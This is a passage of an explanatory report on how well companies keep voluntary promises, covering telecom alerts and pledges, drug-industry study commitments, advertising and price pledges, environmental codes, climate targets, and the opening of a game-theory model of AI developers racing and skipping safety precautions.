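### Warnings before extra charges

The industry's agreement on usage alerts went much better than its guidelines on cramming. In 2010 the FCC estimated that about 30 million Americans had experienced "bill shock", a sudden, unexpected increase in their mobile bill. A common cause was going over a monthly allowance without realising it. That October the FCC proposed a rule that would require carriers to warn customers.

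A year later the carriers' trade body, CTIA, announced an industry code instead. Carriers serving about 97 per cent of American mobile customers agreed to send free alerts when people approached and exceeded their limits for calls, texts and data, and when they were about to pay extra for using a phone abroad. The carriers had to introduce at least two of the four kinds of alert by October 2012 and the rest by 17 April 2013.

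The FCC put its rule on hold and published a chart of the alerts each carrier offered. The large national carriers appear to have had all four kinds in place by about the final deadline. The chart cannot show whether every alert reached the customer in time, and the carriers had already been sending some alerts before they signed. But the promise was specific enough that any customer could have noticed if a carrier had ignored it.

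Carriers did give up some income from customers who would otherwise have gone over their limits. The loss was probably modest, because carriers were also starting to sell larger allowances and unlimited plans, and customers who got an unexpectedly high bill often demanded a refund or left.

### The pandemic pledge

On 13 March 2020, as Americans began to work and study at home, FCC chairman Ajit Pai asked phone and internet companies to sign the Keep Americans Connected pledge. Companies that signed promised that for 60 days they would not disconnect homes or small businesses that could not pay because of the pandemic, would waive late fees, and would open their public Wi-Fi hotspots to everyone. More than 700 companies signed, and Pai persuaded them to extend the pledge to the end of June.

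Keeping this promise cost money. AT&T's accounts for the second quarter of 2020 show that it was still serving more than 300,000 mobile customers whom it would normally have disconnected for not paying. AT&T had little reason to invent these customers, because it subtracted them from its reported customer total, which made its results look worse to investors.

Some companies disconnected people anyway. Customers sent the FCC hundreds of complaints in the first weeks, some saying that a company had cut them off or refused to apply the pledge to them. That is a small number compared with the tens of millions of households the signatories served, but complaints don't show how often companies broke the pledge. Many people who lost their connection would not have known that the pledge existed or how to complain, and some who did complain may not have qualified. The pledge covered only people who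 couldn't pay because of the pandemic, and companies often expected customers to contact them and explain this.

The evidence suggests that the large companies mostly kept the pledge, though no one tested it the way groups tested the European hate speech code. The pledge was also short, and companies could disconnect people again from July 2020, while the pandemic was still going on. Customers still owed their unpaid bills when the pledge ended.

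### Britain's code on broadband speeds

British internet providers used to advertise the highest speed their technology could reach, although many customers got far less because they lived far from the telephone exchange. In 2008 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, persuaded most large providers to sign a voluntary code. From that December, the code called on them to give each customer an estimate of the speed their line could support before the customer signed a contract.

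Ofcom then had people pose as customers and telephone the providers. In results published in 2010, about 85 per cent of the callers received a speed estimate, but about four in ten had to press for one. Around three-quarters were not told that their actual speed would probably be lower than the estimate. Most salespeople therefore did what the code literally required, but customers still got the wrong impression of the speed they would get.

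Ofcom warned the industry that it might make a formal rule, but it chose to rewrite the code instead. The version that took effect in 2011 asked providers to give speeds as a range, and let customers leave without a penalty in the first three months if their connection was much slower than promised and the provider could not fix it. A 2015 revision removed the three-month limit. Since March 2019, signatories have had to tell customers before the sale what speed to expect at busy times and what minimum is guaranteed. If the speed falls below the minimum, the provider has 30 days to fix it before the customer can leave. The right to leave also covers phone or television services bought in the same package.

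The revisions made the code easier to enforce. In 2008 its success depended on what salespeople said on the phone, which Ofcom could learn only by making test calls. By 2019 customers could measure their speed at home and stop paying the provider if it was too low. This does little for people who don't know about the right or have no better provider to switch to. The stricter wording also doesn't show that providers complied. But Ofcom had tested the first version and used what it learned about the code's failures to revise it.

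| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Carriers' location data pledges, 2018 | Kept late by AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon; Sprint ended its contracts, signed new ones and stopped in May 2019 |
| Guidelines against unauthorised landline charges, 1998 | Kept in part at best; failed to stop widespread abuse |
| Verizon's fibre for all New York City households by 2014 | Kept in part; a 2020 settlement required 500,000 more homes |
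| T-Mobile's promise of more jobs after buying Sprint | Probably broken |
| T-Mobile's three-year promise on prices | Apparently kept; prices rose on many older plans after it expired |
| Steps to create a fourth mobile carrier | Largely carried out, but the new network did not last |
| Usage alerts, 2011 | Apparently kept by the large carriers |
| Pandemic pledge, 2020 | Apparently kept by most large companies, with hundreds of early complaints |
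| Ofcom's speed code, 2008 version | Kept to the letter in about 85 per cent of test calls; Ofcom later strengthened it |

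## Did drug companies keep their promises?

Drug companies finish most of the studies they volunteer to do for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though often late. The FDA keeps a list of these promises, so the evidence doesn't depend on complaints. The industry did worse under its advertising codes, and most of its promises about prices were short or narrow.

### Studies promised after approval

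A company usually tests a new drug on a few thousand people at most before selling it. Those tests can miss rare side effects and may not show how well the drug works over many years, so the FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will study it further. Postmarketing commitments are studies the company agrees to do voluntarily, while postmarketing requirements are studies that a law or regulation obliges it to do.

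Until 2007 the FDA could require these studies in only a few situations, such as when it had let a company postpone testing a drug in children. A law passed that year let it also require studies of serious safety risks, and fine companies that failed to do them without good cause. *FDA is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes these powers. They do not extend to commitments, but companies must report every year on their commitments to study a drug's safety or effectiveness.

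*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known count. It covers the 614 studies set up in 2009 and 2010, with requirements and commitments combined. After five to six years, 54 per cent of the studies were complete, 25 per cent were delayed or ongoing, and 20 per cent had not started.

FDA officials disputed this (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). They said that requirements and commitments should be counted separately, and that the 20 per cent included studies that companies might have started and later stopped. By their count, 88 per cent of requirements were on schedule.

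The officials' first two points were reasonable, but their 88 per cent is not a completion rate. The FDA counts a study as on schedule if its planned start date has not arrived. In September 2024 companies had not begun the studies for 616 of the 1,147 open requirements that the agency listed as on schedule.

Following all the studies from one year is more useful. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* shows what had happened by September 2024 to the studies set up in fiscal year 2018, six to seven years earlier.

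| Status in September 2024 | Commitments (100) | Requirements (316) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 69% | 35% |
| Final report submitted, FDA still to decide | 6% | 6% |
| Released by the FDA | 13% | 20% |
| Unfinished but on schedule | 2% | 15% |
| Delayed | 10% | 24% |

The FDA releases a company from a promised study if the study is no longer feasible or useful, or if the drug's approval has ended. These released commitments were neither kept nor broken. The 69 per cent of commitments fulfilled includes studies that companies finished late, because the FDA stops calling a study delayed once it has the final report. Companies fulfilled a similar share, 71 per cent, of the following year's commitments.

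Companies finish more of these studies if the FDA keeps asking. In 2007 Congress told the agency to review annually every study that was open on 27 September that year. The FDA's *Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* covers 1,553 of these studies at its main drug centre. By the end of 2024 companies had fulfilled 1,119 of them, or 72 per cent. The FDA had released companies from another 406, and 28 were still open after more than 17 years.

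This list mixes commitments with requirements, but most of the studies were probably voluntary. Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019), in *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, cite an estimate that companies agreed to about 90 per cent of postmarketing studies between 1990 and 2004 without being legally required to. The list also leaves out all studies that companies completed before the review began, so slow studies make up too large a share of it.

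*New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), a review of 27 academic studies and dozens of government reports, likewise found that companies completed commitments more often than requirements. It found no completion rate above two-thirds for either. More than half of the companies' studies produced new information for doctors or led the regulator to act.

Siebert and colleagues recently reported that companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, a much higher rate of 86 per cent (Al-Faruque, 2026). But those trials concerned only 59 of the 370 drugs in the analysis, whereas 97 of the 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 had at least one requirement. Siebert and colleagues counted only clinical trials, which explains some of the difference, but the 88 trials may still be an unusual group, so the FDA's complete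 lists are a better guide.

### Why companies kept more of the voluntary promises

Surprisingly, companies fulfilled voluntary studies at twice the rate of studies they could be fined for neglecting. This is probably mainly because the voluntary studies were easier.

Wallach and colleagues examined 331 commitments that companies made when the FDA approved their drugs between 2009 and 2012. Only 33 were for new clinical trials, while most of the rest concerned matters such as manufacturing. The FDA leaves manufacturing commitments out of its annual figures, but even the others were often modest. Of the 89 that companies had to report on publicly, 15 were only to finish a trial that was already running or submit its results. The new trials typically lasted less than two months.

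Many requirements are for studies in children, which take much longer. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, found that companies had planned for these studies to take 5.6 years on average. Of the 222 that were due by the end of 2024, companies had finished 24 per cent by the original deadline and 55 per cent overall. More than half had received extra time.

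These paediatric studies are the main reason that requirements run late more often than commitments. In September 2024, companies were behind schedule on 41 per cent of open paediatric requirements, 23 per cent of other open requirements, and 20 per cent of open commitments. The paediatric figure would have been higher if the FDA had not reset the schedule whenever it granted an extension.

The FDA also has weaker legal powers to enforce paediatric studies than other requirements. It can send a public letter to a company that misses the final deadline, but the law forbids it to fine the company. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, found 65 delayed studies. The FDA had sent letters for nine of them, and companies later completed two of those nine.

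By 2017 the FDA had not fined anyone under its ten-year-old power to do so, and Mezher found only one warning letter about a late study since 2012, sent to Merck over its diabetes drugs. The comparison therefore can't show whether companies would have finished more studies if they had expected to be fined.

Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company kept a particular promise. Wallach and colleagues searched the FDA's records and the companies' own announcements for the 27 new clinical trials that were subject to public reporting. Companies had fulfilled 11 and submitted a final report for one more, but the search found no current information about nine. Depending on what happened to those nine, companies had finished between 44 and 78 per cent of the trials. The inspector general did not examine commitments in 2016, on the grounds that they were voluntary.

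Companies sometimes fail even to report on their progress. In the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA expected 750 annual reports covering requirements, commitments or both, and did not receive 101 of them.

The promises probably led to some research that would not otherwise have happened. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* looked at drugs for which companies had neither promised nor been told to do a clinical study. Only 12 per cent of the later trials of these drugs tested solely the use the FDA had first approved. Companies and other researchers seem to prefer to look for new uses when they are free to choose.

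### Drugs approved before the evidence is complete

The FDA sometimes approves a drug for a serious disease because it improves a measurement, such as tumour size, that is likely to predict a benefit. In return for this accelerated approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug helps patients. The trial is a legal requirement, much like a merger condition, but the company gets its approval before it has to complete the trial.

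HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022) covered all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre granted between 1992 and 2021. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

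These figures leave out trials that companies finished late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) included them in its examination of 177 trials for approvals granted between 2012 and 2021. It found that 54 per cent had missed their deadlines, according to Eglovitch (2023). NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* reported that 28 per cent of the studies still required were missing from the public trial registry, which suggested that companies had not begun them.

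Most of the older drugs were eventually shown to work. Of the 111 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2011, 88 had become full approvals by the end of 2021, 18 had been withdrawn, and five were still awaiting a final decision, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. A withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the company broke its promise, because a company that runs the trial and gets a bad result has done what it agreed to do.

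Companies have reasons to delay. Once a drug is on sale, patients are less willing to join a trial in which they might not get it. A bad result could also end the drug's sales, while a slow trial lets them continue.

The drug maker Sarepta shows how long these delays can last. In 2016 the FDA approved Sarepta's first drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, despite sharp disagreement among the agency's staff. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, report that Sarepta failed to produce confirmatory evidence on time but kept selling the drug. In November 2025 it published results from trials of two similar drugs. The drugs had not improved patients' ability to climb stairs significantly more than a placebo had, but Sarepta still planned to seek full approval.

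In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also required companies to report on progress every six months and gave the agency a faster way to withdraw a drug.

The FDA has used these powers. In March 2024 it rejected two applications from Regeneron for a blood cancer drug because of slow progress on confirmatory trials, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that most confirmatory trials for the drugs approved in 2023 were at least under way. When the maker of Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, contested the drug's withdrawal, the process took seven months, compared with 11 and 30 months in two earlier disputes.

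The law is probably not responsible for all of the recent improvement. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, but it had begun working to withdraw more of them before the law passed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average wait for full approval of a cancer drug fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. The real fall may be smaller, because the slowest trials of recent drugs have not finished and so are not yet included in the average.

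Some evidence suggests the law will help. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished confirmatory trials faster if they had started them before approval, but companies that were confident in a drug may have been quicker to both start and finish them. In September 2024, 19 of the 113 open studies for accelerated approvals were behind schedule. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 35 out of 104 in 2022, because the inspector general had counted drug applications instead of studies.

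### Promises to publish trial results

Drug companies have often published trials that favored their drugs and left others unpublished. In July 2013 the main American and European trade bodies, PhRMA and EFPIA, adopted joint principles on sharing trial data. Their members promised to let qualified researchers request data on individual patients, to publish summaries of the reports they gave regulators, and to submit all their large late-stage trials for publication whatever the results. Europe's drug regulator was then planning to release much of this information itself.

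*Pharmaceutical companies' policies on access to trial data, results, and methods* (Goldacre, Lane and colleagues, 2017) compared the written policies of 42 companies with the industry's promises and other standards. Among 23 of the largest companies, 21 had promised to register all their trials and 22 to post summary results. But many policies gave no deadline, and only six covered trials of unlicensed drugs and unapproved uses. Two companies' policies fell short of the trade bodies' commitments on registering trials, and three on summary results.

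While that audit tested what companies said they would do, the Good Pharma Scorecard, a project led by the bioethicist Jennifer Miller, examines what they have done. In *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices among large pharmaceutical companies* (2019), Miller and colleagues looked at drugs the FDA approved in 2015. For a typical drug, 95 per cent of patient trials had results available somewhere within six months of approval, but only 42 per cent of the drugs had results available for every trial.

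Companies did worse on sharing the underlying data. A quarter met all the scorecard's standards at first, and a third did after Miller's team showed companies their scores and gave them a chance to improve. Some of these standards went further than the 2013 principles, so a company could fail to meet them without breaking its promise.

For many trials, American law also requires the organisation responsible to post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the trial finishing. Congress passed this law in 2007, and a detailed rule took effect in January 2017. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the rule by September 2019. Only 41 per cent had results posted on time, and 64 per cent had results posted at all.

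Companies complied more often than universities and other non-government organisations, so the overall figures understate the industry's compliance. Ignoring the law carried little risk, though. The FDA could fine an offender more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone when DeVito and colleagues published their study.

Six years later, many trials still did not comply with the law. An FDA analysis found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to fall under it. This was somewhat lower than the 36 per cent in 2019, but the two analyses may have selected trials differently. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that they had "not historically seen a lot of enforcement" of this law.

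Companies reported more reliably on the trials they had volunteered to do for the FDA. Wallach and colleagues found registry results for 22 of 23 such trials that had ended, though this is a small sample and RAPS noted that most of the results were late. Companies probably found these trials harder to ignore because FDA staff were waiting for the findings.

### Advertising codes

In Britain and Sweden, drug companies' trade bodies write codes on how their members may promote medicines, and set up panels to rule on complaints. Governments rely heavily on these panels, although misleading drug advertising is also illegal. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) collected nine years of the panels' rulings in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden 2004–2012*.

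The panels found breaches in 597 cases in Britain and 536 in Sweden, or more than one a week in each country. Most involved misleading claims. The panels treated nearly a fifth of the breaches as particularly serious, and seven companies each committed more than ten serious breaches.

These numbers do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many advertisements and sales visits complied. They also depend on how hard people looked for breaches. Sweden has less than a sixth of Britain's population but recorded almost as many breaches. One likely reason is that the Swedish system employed someone to check advertising, whose checks led to 47 per cent of its complaints. In Britain, active monitoring led to two complaints in nine years, and the rest came from doctors, rival companies and others. The British panel therefore probably missed many breaches that a Swedish-style monitor would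 have found.

Breaking the codes cost companies very little. The charges averaged €765,000 a year for the whole industry in Britain (about 0.005 per cent of sales) and €447,000 in Sweden (about 0.014 per cent). The British panel could also publicly reprimand a company or audit its procedures, which may have worried managers more than the money. But some companies still ignored earlier rulings. Zetterqvist and colleagues examined 40 serious cases involving diabetes and urological drugs, and in nine of them a company had failed to honour an undertaking to the panel.

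The United States allows companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public. In the summer of 2005, Bill Frist, the Republican leader of the Senate, asked companies not to advertise new drugs for two years, and the trade body PhRMA soon announced its own advertising code. One provision was that companies should keep advertisements away from audiences too young for them. A revision that took effect in 2009 specified that material unsuitable for children should appear only where about 90 per cent of the audience were expected to be adults.

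Arnold and Oakley (2013), in *The Politics and Strategy of Industry Self-Regulation*, checked whether advertising for the erectile dysfunction drugs Viagra, Cialis and Levitra followed the industry's code from 2006 to 2009, using several kinds of evidence, including data on television audiences. The five companies that marketed the drugs consistently broke the code, even though their leaders had pledged to follow it.

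Arnold and Oakley estimated that children were exposed to these advertisements more than 100 billion times. That is almost one exposure a day for every American child for four years, which seems high, and audience data don't measure whether a child was paying attention. The finding of repeated breaches doesn't depend on the exact total. But Arnold and Oakley chose an especially controversial type of drug, so we can't tell from their results how often companies broke the code when advertising other medicines.

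### Price pledges

In 1990 Merck promised to keep its average price increases in line with inflation. Many of its large competitors had made similar promises by 1993, when President Clinton was preparing a health reform that might have controlled drug prices. The industry's trade body asked the Justice Department to approve an agreement among companies to limit price increases. The department refused because competitors are not normally allowed to agree on prices.

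Price increases did slow. According to the government's consumer price index, prescription drug prices rose by 9.9 per cent in 1991, 3.4 per cent in 1994 and 1.9 per cent in 1995. Ellison and Wolfram's *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (2006) found that the companies most vulnerable to regulation were more likely to take steps to prevent it, including coordinating the size of their price increases, as Maxwell and colleagues' model of voluntary promises would predict.

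However, the slowdown continued after Clinton's reform failed in 1994, so the political threat cannot fully explain it. Insurers were also bargaining harder over prices, and a 1990 law required companies to pay larger rebates to Medicaid if they raised prices faster than inflation. The promise covered only average increases, so companies could still raise some prices sharply and charge whatever they liked for new drugs.

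The next promises covered a much shorter period. In May 2018 President Trump predicted that companies would soon announce "voluntary massive drops in prices". Pfizer instead raised dozens of prices on 1 July, and Trump criticised it publicly. Pfizer then agreed to postpone the increases until the end of the year or until Trump's drug-pricing plan took effect, whichever came first. Several competitors also said they would not raise prices again in 2018.

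The Associated Press examined list prices for the first seven months of that year and found 96 increases for every cut. Most of that period came before the promises, so the figure doesn't show that companies broke them. Pfizer announced in November that it would raise the price of 41 drugs in January 2019. It had kept the literal terms of its promise, which delayed price increases for patients by about six months. Merck promised more, saying that its average price after discounts would not rise faster than inflation in any year, but outsiders usually can't see the discounts on individual drugs.

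In July 2025 Trump wrote to 17 large drug companies demanding lower prices, while threatening tariffs on imported medicines. Pfizer reached the first agreement in September, and by mid-January 2026 all but one of the 17 had made a deal. Companies generally agreed to charge Medicaid prices similar to what other rich countries pay, to launch new drugs at comparable prices, and to sell some medicines directly to patients at a discount. In return they got a three-year reprieve from the tariffs.

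These agreements did not stop list prices from rising. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that companies planned to raise the prices of at least 350 brand-name drugs in January 2026, compared with more than 250 a year earlier, based on figures from the research firm 3 Axis Advisors. The median increase was about 4 per cent. Companies also planned to cut the prices of about nine drugs. They planned to cut the price of one of these, the diabetes drug Jardiance, by more than 40 per cent, but Medicare had already negotiated a much lower price for it under a 2022 law.

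Raising list prices did not break the agreements as the companies had described them, because the companies had not promised a general price freeze. Medicaid already received large rebates, so the new prices may have saved it less than the announcements implied. The companies and the government kept the full terms confidential when they announced the deals, so outsiders could not check whether the companies were complying.

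| Promise or duty | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Postmarketing commitments from fiscal 2018 | 69% fulfilled by September 2024, some of them late; 10% delayed |
| Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval (legally required) | 54% of 177 trials missed their deadlines; most older drugs eventually won full approval |
| Trade bodies' principles on trial results, 2013 | Kept in part; most large companies adopted suitable policies, often without deadlines |
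| US law on posting trial results, checked in 2019 | 41% of trials reported on time and 64% at all, including trials not run by companies |
| British and Swedish advertising codes, 2004–2012 | Breaches in 1,133 cases; failure rate unknown |
| US advertising code, erectile dysfunction drugs, 2006–2009 | Repeatedly broken, according to Arnold and Oakley |
| Price pledges of the early 1990s | Increases slowed sharply, partly for other reasons |
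| Pfizer's pause on price increases, 2018 | Kept to the letter; increases resumed in January 2019 |
| Pricing agreements of 2025–26 | Impossible to verify from the terms announced |

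## Do firms that sign a voluntary code behave better than firms that do not?

By September 2024, drug companies had fulfilled 69 per cent of the studies they volunteered to do in fiscal year 2018, but nobody knows how many of those studies they would have done anyway. Any compliance rate has this problem. If 80 per cent of the firms that signed a code filter their waste water, the code may have achieved a great deal or nothing, depending on how many similar firms that did not sign also do so.

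Comparing signatories with other firms shows a code's effect only if the two groups would have behaved alike without it, and usually they wouldn't have. The code will look more effective than it is if it attracts firms that already behave well, and less effective if it attracts firms that behave badly. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing firms of the same size and industry, by tracking changes over time, or by finding something that pushed a firm to join but had no direct effect on its conduct. Many of the best studies are about American factories, because they must report their toxic releases whether or not they belong to a code.

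### Responsible Care

The most studied industry code is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which listed more than 100 management practices.

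The code specified what firms had to set up but not how much they had to achieve. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but each firm chose its own target. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a firm could have met this requirement with a programme to save office paper. Firms assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that ignored the code, but it had never done so.

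King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. Firms whose plants released more than this were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large and well-known firms.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their releases rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

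The code may not be responsible for the whole difference. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left, so this test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, or already made the easy cuts. The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted releases, and King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members misses some of the good the code did.

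Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the question of who joins. They used the fact that a firm joins as a whole, while pollution differs from plant to plant. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure over a New Jersey plant leads Dow Chemical to join, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes more than a similar plant outside the programme, the code is a likely cause.

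The 2013 study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent non-member plants. The plants in the study were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of reductions.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The working paper, which used 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, put the increase at only 3 to 5 per cent and could not rule out a decrease of up to 2 per cent. The method also assumes that firms do not apply what they learn from cleaning up one plant to their others. But neither version found that the code reduced pollution. We can be fairly confident that Responsible Care did not cut its members' pollution by much in those years, but less confident that it increased it.

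### Free-riders and firms looking for cover

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for these results, one of which is free-riding. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry instead of on the firm responsible. Chemical companies' polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. A firm that spent $10 million on cleaner equipment would therefore share the credit with its rivals, including any that spent nothing.

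The other explanation is adverse selection, in which firms with the worst records are the most eager to join because they gain the most from a code that is open to any firm. King and Lenox describe such a code as a "smoke screen" that makes firms look alike, and suggest that a member could also cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

The evidence for adverse selection is good. In the working paper's simple comparison, pollution per employee was about 20 per cent higher at members' plants than at non-members' plants. Correcting for which firms had joined reduced the gap to 3 to 5 per cent, so most of it was due to dirtier firms signing up.

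Free-riding is harder to demonstrate, because nobody observed managers deciding to rely on other firms' efforts. But the working paper found that pollution per employee was most likely to rise at members' cleaner plants, while some of the dirtier ones improved. This fits free-riding, since a firm can let pollution rise a little at a clean plant without attracting attention.

Yet the same code seems to have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents. Even the lower figure implied savings of $180 million a year. The code may have worked better on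 accidents than on pollution because an explosion stops production and puts a particular company in the news, so a firm that prevents one keeps more of the benefit.

The industry later tightened the programme. In 2002 it told its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that every member had to obtain independent certification from 2005. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with directly helping to improve the programme. The pollution studies cover no year after 2001, so they cannot show whether the changes worked.

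### Certificates and inspectors

Other voluntary environmental programmes have done better. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, dates from 1996. To be certified, a plant must review its environmental practices, plan how to correct problems and make named people responsible. Setting up the system and paying an outside auditor to check it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant. Like Responsible Care, the standard is open to firms with bad records and does not require any particular result.

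Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared 151 certified American plants with more than 3,500 uncertified ones. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as breaking air pollution rules. They adjusted for each plant's record in 1995 and 1996 and for the kinds of plant that tend to seek certification. The average plant was out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time, and certification reduced that share by about 7.7 percentage points. Because so few plants were certified, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they report that certified plants also pollute less on average.

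Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits, which Responsible Care lacked at the time, were part of the reason, but they did not test this. The programmes also differed in other ways, such as ISO 14001's strong reputation among regulators. The studies measured different outcomes too. Potoski and Prakash measured whether firms obeyed laws that inspectors were already enforcing, while the Responsible Care studies measured pollution, much of it legal.

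An auditor's certificate does not guarantee good conduct, as the audits of polluting plants in Gujarat showed. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply, depending partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected those customers to impose.

Government inspectors can have a similar influence. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 that had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Those with a history of breaking the rules, the ones a regulator would most like to change, were much less likely to follow through.

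Short and Toffel also found that facilities followed through more often when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. This is awkward for regulators, because industries often promise something only when threatened with a law. Firms under threat may make promises they don't want to keep, though inspections make it harder to neglect a promise afterwards. Firms that volunteer without being threatened may also have cared more about the rules already. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace traditional enforcement.

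### Climate targets and their missing consequences

Jiang and colleagues counted 88 known failures to meet corporate climate targets for 2020, of which the news media covered only three. Companies that missed their targets did not, on the whole, suffer a significant fall in their share price, worse press, lower environmental ratings or more environmental proposals from shareholders. The one exception was that the rating agency MSCI marked down companies that had missed unambitious targets. Companies' press coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced their targets, so a company could benefit from announcing a target and then miss it with almost no penalty.

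Investors may have punished the companies whose failures made the news. Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 6 per cent, and FedEx's about 4 per cent, compared with what investors would normally have expected in the days around the articles. Both then faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Other news could have moved the shares, and two cases are weak evidence. But both companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, so any punishment fell on firms that were honest about it. Failing to disclose outcomes was especially common in the energy sector, where two companies reported a missed target and about 39 per cent disclosed no outcome.

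Most companies reported meeting their targets, but that does not show that the targets reduced emissions. Companies with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others that disclosed emissions to the same database, so adverse selection, in which worse companies are more likely to set targets, was not the main problem. But companies that set targets later tended to have worse records, perhaps because they noticed that nobody punished failure. Targets have since become so common among large companies that having one does little to distinguish a company from its peers. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

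### A model in which someone punishes cheats

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used game theory to work out when commitments could make AI developers more careful. Their results follow from the assumptions of a mathematical model and are not evidence of how any company behaves.

In the model, two developers race for a prize. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. A developer's payoff is its winnings per unit of time, so finishing sooner is worth more.

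Suppose that the prize is worth 100, that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and that it brings a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Leaving aside small costs and earnings along the way, a developer can expect to win:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Skips precautions | 75 | 37.5 |

Each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, but if both skip them, both end up with less than if both had been careful. More generally, if *s* is the speed of a developer that skips precautions (a careful one has a speed of 1) and *p* is the chance of disaster, developers tend to be less careful than is good for them as a group when

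1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*)

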